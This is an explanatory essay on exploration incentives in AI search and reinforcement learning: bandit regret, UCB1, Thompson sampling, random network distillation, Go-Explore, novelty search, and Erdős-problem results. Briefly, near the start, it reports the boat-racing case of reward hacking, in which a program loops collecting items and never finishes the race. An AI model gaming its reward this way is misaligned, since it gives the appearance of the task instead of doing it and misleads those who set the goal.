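# Whether exploration incentives can make AI systems generate novel out-of-distribution proposals

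## What a fixed objective leaves out and what exploration incentives add

An exploration incentive is a reward or selection rule that makes an AI system favour candidates because they are uncertain, rarely tried or different from earlier ones. Researchers add such incentives to systems that would otherwise optimise a fixed objective, a scoring rule that ranks every candidate and stays the same throughout the search. Without them, these systems tend to return whatever the objective already ranks highly. That is often what users want, but it becomes a limitation when they want a proposal (a move in a game, a program, a proof, a design, a plan or a research idea) that is both different from earlier ones and better, because many objectives encode what worked before. Researchers disagree about whether exploration incentives produce such proposals or merely stranger ones.

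### How a system searches and learns

Most of these systems run the same loop: they generate candidates, score them and keep the best. In the version that *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026), a study of programs that search for scientific equations, describes as standard, a language model proposes solutions, a scorer ranks them, and the top few become "parents" for the model to modify in the next round. *Organon* (2026), which concerns a similar system for scientific discovery, has the loop in symbols. Let $f$ be the scorer and $x_0$ a baseline solution. The system generates and scores further candidates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, up to some budget, and returns a candidate $x^*$ for which

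$$f(x^*) = \max_{0 \le i \le n} f(x_i),$$

which is just the one with the highest score. So the output depends on which candidates get into the set and on what score $f$ gives each of them.

An imaginary firm designs footbridges this way. Its scorer, a statistical model of past designs and how they fared, rates each new design from 0 to 1 on how well the bridge is likely to do. A standard beam bridge gets 0.60, and a thin folded shell with little precedent gets 0.40. The firm can afford a detailed study of only one design, so it picks the beam bridge. Perhaps 0.40 was about right, since there is usually a good reason a design is rare. But the records contain so few comparable bridges that the score is close to a guess, and the firm won't find out whether it was right because it never studies the shell.

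Reinforcement learning builds a loop of this kind into training. A program acts and receives a number (the reward) for how things went, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Much of the recent argument concerns language models, which take a stretch of text, assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, pick one at random according to those probabilities, and repeat. The probabilities come from pre-training on massive collections of text. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning, with a reward for the whole answer. The model before the reinforcement learning under study is called the base model, and showing that the training added something new requires comparing the trained model with the base model.

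*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the source of the reward "sets the ceiling" for whatever the training produces. The paper describes the classic case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the designers intended. A program in a boat-racing game earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

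The most dependable rewards come from a verifier, a procedure that reliably determines whether a proposal works. A test suite does this for software, and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, does it for mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the language model Claude. The proof was released as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*), which is too long for a human referee to read.

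The footbridge firm has nothing comparable, only an estimate based on precedent. This difference affects how conventional the results are. Yang and colleagues trace AlphaGo's celebrated move 37 in the board game Go to a reward that did not prescribe how to play, whereas a scorer that measures resemblance to past successes in effect prescribes the approach.

### Three ways to lose a good proposal

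Even if the unusual bridge would be the better one, the firm can still end up without it. How to fix this depends on where in the process the design is lost.

The generator may never produce the folded shell. If it turns up once in a thousand designs, a run of 100 designs includes it with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, about 10%. An incentive that raises the rate to one in a hundred raises that probability to 63%. If the rate is zero, the incentive can't raise it, since a reward can strengthen only outputs that the model has sampled. The effect is less clear when the rate is very low but not zero. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. A proof that needs twenty right choices in a row, each with a 50% chance, turns up about once in a million attempts. A novelty reward (a reward for differing from earlier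 outputs) might help a model find it, or might only make the attempts more varied.

Ordinary training can make this kind of loss worse. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes a "creative paradox" in which learning from past creative successes makes those successes more likely to recur, when the goal was to produce something new.

The scorer may also undervalue a design that the generator did produce, as in the example. An exploration bonus, which adds to the score of uncertain or rarely tried options, could raise the shell's score past 0.60 and put it on the shortlist. If engineers then simulate the bridge or load a scale model, they get evidence the scorer never had and can revise the estimate. But if the firm only runs the shortlist through the same scorer again, the standard design wins by 0.60 to 0.40. In the notation of *Organon*, an incentive can change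 which $x$ the system visits but does not change $f$. A bonus therefore helps correct a bad score only if a better test is available and someone can pay for it.

A score can also be accurate for a design as it stands but misleading about what the design could become. The shell might deserve its 0.40 as drawn, yet lead after three rounds of redesign to a bridge that beats every standard one. A loop that keeps only the current best design would discard the shell before the first redesign. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that ambitious objectives are routinely deceptive, meaning that local improvements in the score lead away from the best solution. In their example, a simulated biped has to learn to walk. Its first attempts all fall over, and rewarding whichever attempt falls the farthest brings it no closer to walking.

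Lehman and Stanley's other evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users evolved pictures by branching from ones they liked. Recognisable cars and butterflies emerged there, but their close ancestors mostly looked like something else, and when researchers set the finished pictures as targets, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. This is good evidence against fixed targets but weaker evidence for rewarding novelty, because users chose pictures for their looks at every step. Still, an exploration incentive can plainly help with stepping stones, if only by keeping low-scoring candidates long enough for something else to develop from them. It also keeps dead ends, and Lehman and Stanley grant that no general method escapes deception on every problem.

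### New to whom, and good by what measure

A proposal is out-of-distribution if it is improbable under some reference distribution, so the term means little until that distribution is specified. Here, it could be the model's own outputs, its training data, or the existing work of a field.

Novelty is easiest to measure against the model's own outputs. *CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine creativity, defines it as the distance between a model's solution and its default one. Albalak and colleagues similarly use the average distance from a set of reference answers to the same prompt. Measuring novelty against training data is harder, because large language models are trained on so much data that it is difficult to say what lies outside it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore begins its experiments with a toy model trained only on stories with almost no typing errors. Misspelt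 words were out-of-distribution for that model, even though they are common in everyday writing.

When people ask whether a machine has discovered something, they usually mean something new compared with a field's existing work. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in all of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) illustrates the distinction with calculus, which was new to Newton, and creative of him, even if Leibniz developed it first.

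A similar case arose in December 2025, when Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia found a correct counterexample for problem 397, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, found no sign in its logs that it had taken the solution from the literature. The problem later turned out to be a variant of one from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the solution was ordinary to the field. It was apparently new to the system, but Feng and colleagues allow that the model may have absorbed the answer in pre-training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

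An incentive that measures novelty against the model's own outputs can push a model toward ideas that it rarely produces but that are already in textbooks. Albalak and colleagues expect the gap between what is new to a model and what is new to humanity to close, because models absorb ever more of what humanity knows. That is plausible if novelty is measured against what a model has read, but less so if it is measured against what the model usually writes, which by their own account often repeats the same few ideas.

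Novelty of any of these kinds is easy to produce, since a random string of letters is new. Kant already allowed for "original nonsense", and the standard definition of creativity in psychology requires value as well as novelty. Albalak and colleagues apply that definition by multiplying an answer's distance from the reference answers by its quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Gibberish with a distance of 0.9 and a quality of 0.05 scores 0.045. A polished cliché with a distance of 0.05 and a quality of 0.9 scores the same, while an answer with a distance of 0.5 and a quality of 0.8 scores 0.40. Multiplying prevents novelty from substituting for quality, but the quality figure still has to come from a scorer, whose ratings of unfamiliar answers may be as uncertain as those of the footbridge firm's scorer.

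In the Erdős project, few correct solutions both answered the intended problem and seemed new. Graders reached a definite verdict on 200 candidate solutions and found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Of the remaining 13, 5 seemed to be new. The team had earlier counted 9 as new, but that number fell as it searched the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that results in such tallies can change category when someone finds prior work, so the number could fall again. AI systems have since proved far harder theorems, but a proof checker still can't certify that a correct proof is new, and Feng and colleagues found novelty harder to establish than correctness.

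### Four views

Researchers disagree about what exploration incentives can achieve largely because they disagree about why good proposals are missed. Some think the scores rest on too little data, and that a bonus for uncertain options would gather the data needed to correct them. Lehman and Stanley think the problem is the objective itself, at least for ambitious goals, and would reward novelty for its own sake. More sceptical researchers think the generator is the limit, because a bonus can shift probability among things the base model could already produce but cannot add what the model lacks. Even *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), which argues for deliberate exploration, treats it as a question whether exploration can "move beyond sharpening the base model". Others think varied attempts and a reliable test are enough without an exploration incentive. Richard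 Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes close to this view in a speech covered in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and says the main thing generative AI lacks is evaluation. The disagreement depends on four factual questions: whether more evidence would correct the scorer's errors, whether low-scoring candidates lead to better ones often enough to be worth keeping, whether the base model gives the good proposal any appreciable probability, and whether anyone has a verifier for the problem.

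## The view that exploration corrects mistaken estimates

The folded shell may have scored low only because there is too little data on it. Statisticians have worked on this kind of problem since the 1930s, and reinforcement learning uses their solution, which leaves the objective unchanged. Getting the highest total score over a long run requires using some trials on options that look worse, because one of them may be better and gain far more points than those trials lost. On this view, exploration doesn't need a separate preference for novelty, since optimising the objective already requires exploration whenever the estimates are uncertain.

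### Bandits and regret

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses among several slot machines. Each machine pays out at random around a fixed average that the player doesn't know, and the player sees only the payouts of the machines they choose. The footbridge firm would have this problem if it built many small bridges instead of one and scored each 1 if it came in on budget and 0 if it didn't. The beam and the folded shell would then be two machines with unknown success rates.

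Theorists compare strategies by their regret, the expected loss from not having played the best machine every time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define it after $n$ rounds as

$$R_n = \mu^* n - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mu_j \, \mathbb{E}[T_j(n)],$$

where $K$ is the number of machines, $\mu_j$ is the average payout of machine $j$, $\mu^*$ is the highest of these averages, and $T_j(n)$ is the number of times the player has chosen machine $j$. If shells really succeed 80% of the time and beams 60%, a firm that builds 1,000 beams has a regret of 200. The firm can't calculate this figure, because it doesn't know the true rates.

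The greedy strategy, which always chooses the option with the highest estimated success rate, can produce regret that grows forever. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options whose success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The player starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose the player begins with the worst option and it succeeds twice. Its estimate rises, the others stay at 0.5, and the player keeps choosing it. Over time the estimate settles at the correct value of 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the player never tries the two better options.

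A crude remedy is to pick at random in a fixed fraction of rounds. This eventually finds the best option, but the random picks never stop, so regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The random picks also fall equally on options the player has hardly tried and options the player already knows to be bad.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Auer and colleagues' rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), directs the exploration instead. The player tries each option once and from then on chooses the one with the highest index

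$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the option's average so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $t$ is the number of trials of all options together. The second term is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as an option accumulates trials and creeps back up while the trials go elsewhere.

Suppose the firm has built 100 bridges. Ninety were beams, with an average of 0.60, and ten were shells, with an average of 0.40. The indices are

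$$\text{beam: } 0.60 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 100}{90}} \approx 0.92, \qquad \text{shell: } 0.40 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 100}{10}} \approx 1.36,$$

so the firm builds a shell next. A success rate can't exceed 1, which means that 1.36 is no forecast. It is a deliberately generous upper limit: for an option with a given number of trials, the chance that the true rate lies above the index at $t = 100$ is at most one in 100 million.

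If shells went on succeeding 40% of the time, the firm would build about 25 more of them before returning to beams, and would lose roughly five successes by doing so. If their true rate were 0.80, those 25 bridges would typically bring the record to 24 successes out of 35, or 0.69, and the shell would lead even without the bonus. In this example the bonus does what its advocates want, because the firm finds out whether the low score was a mistake while risking only a small, limited loss.

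Auer and colleagues also proved a limit on the total price. For payouts between 0 and 1, UCB1's expected regret after $n$ rounds is at most

$$8 \sum_{j:\,\mu_j < \mu^*} \frac{\ln n}{\Delta_j} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right) \sum_{j} \Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the gap between option $j$ and the best one. With two designs and a gap of 0.20, that comes to about 550 lost successes in a million rounds, against 200,000 for a firm that always chose the worse design. Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so no rule can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

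The guarantee is much less useful over short runs. With a gap of 0.20, nobody can lose more than 20 successes in 100 rounds, but the bound for 100 rounds is about 185 lost successes. The bound drops below the worst possible loss only after nearly 1,500 rounds. UCB1 may do far better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that exploring will help a firm that builds a few dozen bridges.

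Impatience weakens the case further. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) recall a 1974 result by Rothschild about players who discount the future, valuing each round's reward a fixed fraction less than the previous round's. Even the best strategy for such a player eventually settles on a single option, and with some probability that option is the wrong one. An organisation that cares mostly about its next few projects can therefore be right, by its own objective, to leave a better design undiscovered.

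Someone looking for a discovery may care only about the final choice, not the losses during the search. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) calls the gap between that choice and the best option simple regret. By this measure, testing every option equally often beats UCB-type rules in very long runs, but UCB-type rules do better in runs of moderate length with many options because they quickly stop testing poor ones. The right exploration bonus therefore depends on whether losses during the search matter or only the final choice does. A search for unconventional proposals is usually closer to the second case.

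### Choosing by a random draw

Thompson's method, which he proposed in 1933 for assigning patients to medical treatments, explores through random draws instead of the bonus used in UCB1. The player keeps a probability distribution over each option's true success rate. Each round, the player draws one value from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result. When results are successes or failures, each option has a beta distribution with two parameters that start at 1. A success adds 1 to the first parameter and a failure adds 1 to the second, and the distribution narrows as results accumulate.

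Russo and colleagues describe a case that resembles the footbridges. The player rates one option at 0.6 and another at 0.4, each after 1,000 trials, and a third at 0.4 after only a handful. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are the probabilities, given the evidence, that each is the best. The second and third options have the same estimate, but only the third has a realistic chance of beating 0.6, so it gets all the exploration.

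Although the rule contains no explicit bonus, Qu and colleagues show that with two options it amounts to a greedy choice with a correction for uncertainty. In each round, the expected reward $x$ of Thompson's choice is the value that minimises

$$(M - x)^2 + \nu x,$$

where $M$ is the expected payout of whichever option is truly better and $\nu$ measures the remaining uncertainty about which one that is. When $\nu$ is zero, the best choice of $x$ is as high as possible, which is the greedy choice. A larger $\nu$ makes a lower immediate reward acceptable. Under mild conditions, the method's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

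The size of the correction matters a great deal. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends 100 items out of 1,000 to each visitor, over 20,000 rounds. Thompson sampling had a cumulative regret of about 72, and a greedy rule with no bonus had about 135. UCB1, which uses the standard bonus, had about 1,223, roughly nine times the regret of the greedy rule. Russo and colleagues attribute this to the bonus's optimism. It scores a whole list as if every item were as good as the evidence allows, which is extremely unlikely for 100 items at once. When they cut the bonus to 5% of its usual size, regret fell to about 115, better than greedy but still worse than Thompson sampling.

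All of these methods assume that the player will revise its initial opinions in response to evidence. Language models can be poor at this when they choose the options themselves. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) had models play bandit games in which the options had names that were either helpful or misleading about which was best. In a clothing scenario with three options, OLMo-3.1-32B had no regret when the names were helpful. When they were misleading, it chose the same option every time, and its normalised regret at turn 9 was 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all of the options whatever their names and finished with a regret of 0.22 under the misleading ones. Neither is among the strongest current models, and the games were short. Still, OLMo's failure is the one bandit theory describes, in which a mistaken prior survives because the player never collects the evidence that would overturn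 it.

### When nothing comes round twice

Counting trials works if the same options keep coming back. In a video game almost every screen differs slightly from every earlier one, so nearly all counts would be zero or one. Researchers have extended the bonus to such cases by asking how familiar a situation is. In the notation of Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the program that plays, called the agent, receives at each step

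$$r_t = e_t + i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the game's own reward and $i_t$ is the exploration bonus.

When there are few distinct situations, the bonus $i_t$ can be $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a situation that the agent has visited $n$ times, so the hundredth visit earns 0.01 or 0.1. In larger spaces, pseudo-counts replace $n$ with an estimate of how often the agent has seen something similar, based on a statistical model of past screens. Curiosity methods use prediction error instead. The agent predicts what its next action will lead to, and the bonus is the size of its error, on the assumption that it predicts familiar things better than strange ones.

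Random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues' method, also relies on prediction error but makes the question artificial. It uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and it converts each screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ with no particular meaning. The second, the predictor, trains on the screens that the agent visits and learns to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs,

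$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The predictor's error is small on screens that resemble many it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. The agent's bonus grows with this error, so training pushes the agent towards whatever it did to reach an unfamiliar screen. As the predictor trains on the new screen, the bonus for that screen declines. As a check, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

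The method is not specific to games. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) applies the same bonus to molecular graphs, rewarding a program that designs drug candidates for structures unlike those it has already explored. The bonus depends only on the program's own history, so even a well-known molecule would earn the full bonus the first time the program generates it.

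### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of these ideas is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player crosses rooms full of hazards and collects keys to open doors. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, so an agent that acts at random gets almost no guidance from the score. Burda and colleagues reported that an agent with the RND bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human. Even an agent trained only on the bonus, without the game's score, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

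Results on the other hard games in the study were uneven. The bonus raised the score in Venture from 0 to 1,859, above the human average, and in Private Eye from 105 to 8,666, where the human average is about 70,000. It made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall neither agent ever earned a positive reward. RND was good at local exploration, such as finding out what happens when the agent touches an object, but poor at plans that require giving something up first. For example, the last room on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, a player must leave two easier doors shut, but opening them earns an immediate reward, and the agent only rarely happened to leave them shut.

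Russo and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a simple example, in which a player stands in the middle of a long corridor with a reward at one end. A player who reconsiders the direction at every step will wander and is exponentially unlikely to reach either end in the time available, while one who picks a direction at random and keeps to it for the whole episode walks straight to an end. They call the second strategy deep exploration. The example suggests that to produce an unusual long plan, a system must commit to a hypothesis over many steps, and a bonus on each step doesn't automatically make it do so.

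Go-Explore addressed the problem with memory. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that earlier methods failed for two reasons. They lost track of promising places that they had once reached, and when they tried to go back, their own exploratory actions threw them off course. Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of the situations it has encountered. Since it can't store them all, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one "cell". It then repeats a short loop:

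1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, for instance by reloading a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there, in the Atari experiments with 100 random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new route is better.

A second phase trains an agent to imitate the best routes while the game randomly disrupts its actions, because a route that works only when repeated exactly would be useless elsewhere.

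| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 | Burda and colleagues |
| RND bonus | 8,152 | −3 | Burda and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, coarse images as cells | 43,791 | 6,954 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, hand-picked features as cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, hand-picked features, no reloading | 97,728 | 20,093 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
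| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 | Ecoffet and colleagues |

The score rose from 43,791 to 1.7 million, passing the human world record of 1.2 million, because the researchers changed how the system distinguished one cell from another. They defined cells by the agent's room and position instead of by coarse images, and in Montezuma's Revenge they also included its level and keys. A small amount of human knowledge therefore produced a large gain, which is a reason for caution because nobody has an equally obvious list of features for a research idea. Reloading saved states also helped, but it is possible only in a simulator. A trained agent that had to walk back to each cell instead still beat every earlier method.

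An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives the clearest evidence that the archive helped in a way that a bonus could not. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for success. Go-Explore reliably found ways to do it. An agent given a count-based bonus over the same cells found no reward, even with 50 times as much experience, and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Both methods used the same definition of novelty, so better novelty detection can't explain the difference. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute it largely to the bonus-driven agent's inability to return to places it had already reached before exploring further.

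These results give some encouragement that exploration incentives can produce unconventional proposals. The successful routes were far outside the distribution of the agents' own earlier play, and the incentives clearly helped find them. But the routes were not new to the world, since people had been playing the game for decades. The game also scored every attempt cheaply and correctly, whereas the footbridge firm has to pay for each trial.

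### How a bonus misfires

Prediction error has several causes, but only error from too little experience is worth rewarding, because more experience will reduce it. Predictions can also fail because the thing being predicted is random. For example, an agent in a maze with a television showing static can never predict the next picture, so a bonus for prediction error keeps it in front of the screen indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

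The problem also appeared when Burda and colleagues tested a curiosity bonus, based on predicting the next screen, in a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so its predictions kept failing and it kept earning the bonus. Its final score was 400, far below that of the agent with no bonus. In the bridge example, a design whose cost depends on the weather would keep attracting a system that mistook random variation for something it had yet to learn.

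One remedy is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. Static then earns no reward, because watching it doesn't make it more predictable, but measuring improvement takes a lot of computation at scale. In RND, the target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so randomness in that output can't cause persistent error. UCB1 avoids the problem because its bonus depends only on the number of trials, so an option with erratic payouts loses its bonus as quickly as one with steady payouts.

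Once an RND agent trained by Burda and colleagues had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that dangerous situations still carried a bonus because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent had encountered few of them. This habit is harmless in a game but would be serious in a system that acts in the real world.

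An exploration bonus should fade once an option has had a fair trial, but with neural networks it can fade too early. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of two serious drawbacks of RND, along with sensitivity to how the random target network is set up. As the predictor improves, it begins to generalise and matches the target's outputs even for screens the agent has barely seen, so the bonus for those screens shrinks. RND lacks the safeguard in UCB1, whose formula includes a $\ln t$ term that slowly raises the index of any neglected option until the player tries it again. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes a successor to RND that draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution. This allows a more precise analysis of how the bonus declines, but the analysis assumes that the outputs for different situations are independent, which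 may not hold for similar situations.

In some problems, repeated trials teach nothing. UCB1's bonus is useful because payouts are noisy and a few trials leave the average uncertain. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025), which adapts the bonus for training language models, points out that a single attempt settles an answer's value in such cases. So where a verifier exists, one failure leaves no mistaken estimate of that answer's value to correct, and the main uncertainty is about answers that nobody has generated.

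### When nobody supplies the options

A bandit player chooses among a fixed set of machines. The theory covers which one to try next but doesn't explain where a new machine might come from. Some invention is still possible, as the Atari results show. The controller allows only a few actions, but the agents combined them into routes that no programmer had listed.

Learning about untried combinations is possible when experience with their parts carries over. Russo and colleagues use the example of a commuter looking for the fastest way to work. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of road segments, so there are too many to try. But if the commuter times each segment, every trip also gives information about the other routes that share a segment with it. A commuter following a sensible rule can then choose a route that nobody has driven. The same would hold for bridges if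 a joint or a type of deck performed much the same in every design. This approach would fail where the value of an unusual design comes from an interaction between its parts that no earlier design contained.

*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* also covers a continuous range of options, instead of a fixed list, in which similar options have similar average payouts. Regret per round can then approach zero whenever some countable list of options comes arbitrarily close to every other option. Exploration here relies on similarity instead of counting, because testing one design also gives information about similar ones.

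Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, drop even that assumption. In each round the player either tests an option it has already drawn or draws a new one at random from a reservoir. The player must draw enough options to get a good one and run enough tests to recognise it. How well the player can do depends on how common good options are in the reservoir. This is described by a number $\beta$, where the chance of drawing an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best is roughly $\varepsilon^\beta$. About one draw in ten comes within 0.1 of the best if $\beta = 1$, but only about one in 10,000 does if $\beta = 4$.

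When $\beta$ is below 2, the simple regret of the best strategies shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many trials. The error in estimating a single average shrinks at the same rate. When $\beta$ is above 2, the regret shrinks like $n^{-1/\beta}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 16 times as many trials if $\beta = 4$ and about 1,000 times as many if $\beta = 10$. Carpentier and Valko also prove that no algorithm can do essentially better. If good options are rare enough, allocating trials more cleverly helps very little, and the only effective improvement is a better reservoir.

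Having many options can have the opposite effect when good ones are common. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which the number of options is at least the square root of the number of rounds, for example 100 or more options in 10,000 rounds. Standard UCB explores too much in these problems, because even trying every option once uses too many rounds. Considering only a random subset of the options brings regret down to nearly the best achievable rate. In the paper's simulations, the plain greedy rule did even better. If the player drops a good option after poor early results, other good ones remain, so the player gets the benefit of exploration without a bonus. This depends on the paper's assumption that near-best options are plentiful, the case of $\beta = 1$.

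For an AI system that writes its own proposals, the reservoir is the generator. The bonus can govern how the system divides its effort between drawing new proposals and testing those it has. If the proposals share parts, the bonus can also direct the search towards untried combinations. But Carpentier and Valko measure regret against the best option that the reservoir can produce. If the firm's generator never draws a folded shell, the firm can bring its regret to zero by building excellent beams, even if a folded shell would have been better.

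## The view that novelty should be rewarded for its own sake

In the infinite-bandit model, the reservoir never changes, but a search that modifies its earlier candidates builds each round from the ones it kept. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune base their case on this difference. All three have worked in evolutionary computation, which improves candidates through repeated mutation and selection. They think a search for something ambitious should keep candidates because they are different, since those with the best scores are often the wrong ones to build on.

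Stanley and Lehman made the case for general readers in a 2015 book, which FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, quote at length. In one of their examples, the first computer depended on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build a computer. Anyone paying inventors for progress towards a computer would have had no reason to pay for this work. Stanley and Lehman claim that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal, so a score that measures resemblance is a "false compass". They make an exception for modest goals that are only a step away, where following the score works well.

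The finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, is an example of a deceptive objective. To get both fingers out, the wearer has to push them further in. A score based on how far apart the fingers are would fall just as the wearer started to solve the problem.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they were chosen by working backwards from successful inventions. For every vacuum tube there may have been thousands of curiosities that led nowhere. Since nobody can tell in advance which curiosities will lead to something, Stanley and Lehman would reward anything that is genuinely different. They used an algorithm to test whether a search can practically collect so many different things.

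### How novelty search works

The algorithm, novelty search, first appeared in Lehman and Stanley's *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). An ordinary evolutionary algorithm gives each candidate a fitness, which is a score for how well it meets the objective, and breeds from the fittest. Novelty search leaves the rest of the algorithm alone and replaces the fitness with a measure of how unusual the candidate's behaviour is:

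1. The researchers choose a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, it could be the position where the robot stops.
2. The algorithm runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and calculates how isolated it is.
4. If the result is above a threshold, the candidate goes into the archive permanently.
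5. The most isolated candidates become the parents of the next generation.

The measure of isolation is called sparseness. For a candidate $x$ it is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{d(x, y_1) + d(x, y_2) + \dots + d(x, y_k)}{k}.$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the $k$ earlier or current candidates that behave most like $x$, and $d$ measures how much two behaviours differ. In the maze experiments, $d$ is the squared distance between two robots' final positions. With $k = 3$, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from the three nearest robots has a sparseness of $(1 + 4 + 9)/3 \approx 4.7$. One that stops 30, 40 and 50 units away has a sparseness of about 1,667, even if it is further from the exit. The algorithm also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but uses this check only as a stopping condition.

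Burda and colleagues also trained an agent without the task's score, using only the RND bonus. But RND rewards each unfamiliar screen, whereas novelty search rates a whole attempt by its outcome. Novelty search can therefore give a controller full credit for a long route through familiar places that ends somewhere new.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can work despite the infinite number of possible controllers, because many controllers do the same thing and physics limits what a robot can do. Once the search has found a few ways of falling over, a two-legged robot can do something new only by staying upright for longer. Lehman and Stanley also used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

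### Mazes and a walking robot

For their main experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that indicated the rough direction of the goal. Fitness was higher the closer the robot finished to the goal. This measure was deceptive because both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the harder maze, a robot had to go through regions of much lower fitness before it could get out. As a control, a third version of the algorithm chose parents at random.

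| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs, 18,274 evaluations on average | 40 of 40 runs, 56,334 evaluations on average | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | not tested |

In the hard maze, choosing parents by fitness worked no better than choosing them at random. Novelty search solved the maze almost every time, averaging 35,109 evaluations in successful runs. The algorithm and its settings were otherwise the same, so the difference must come from the selection rule. In the medium maze, novelty search also found simpler solutions, with about 25 connections per network compared with 67 for fitness-based search.

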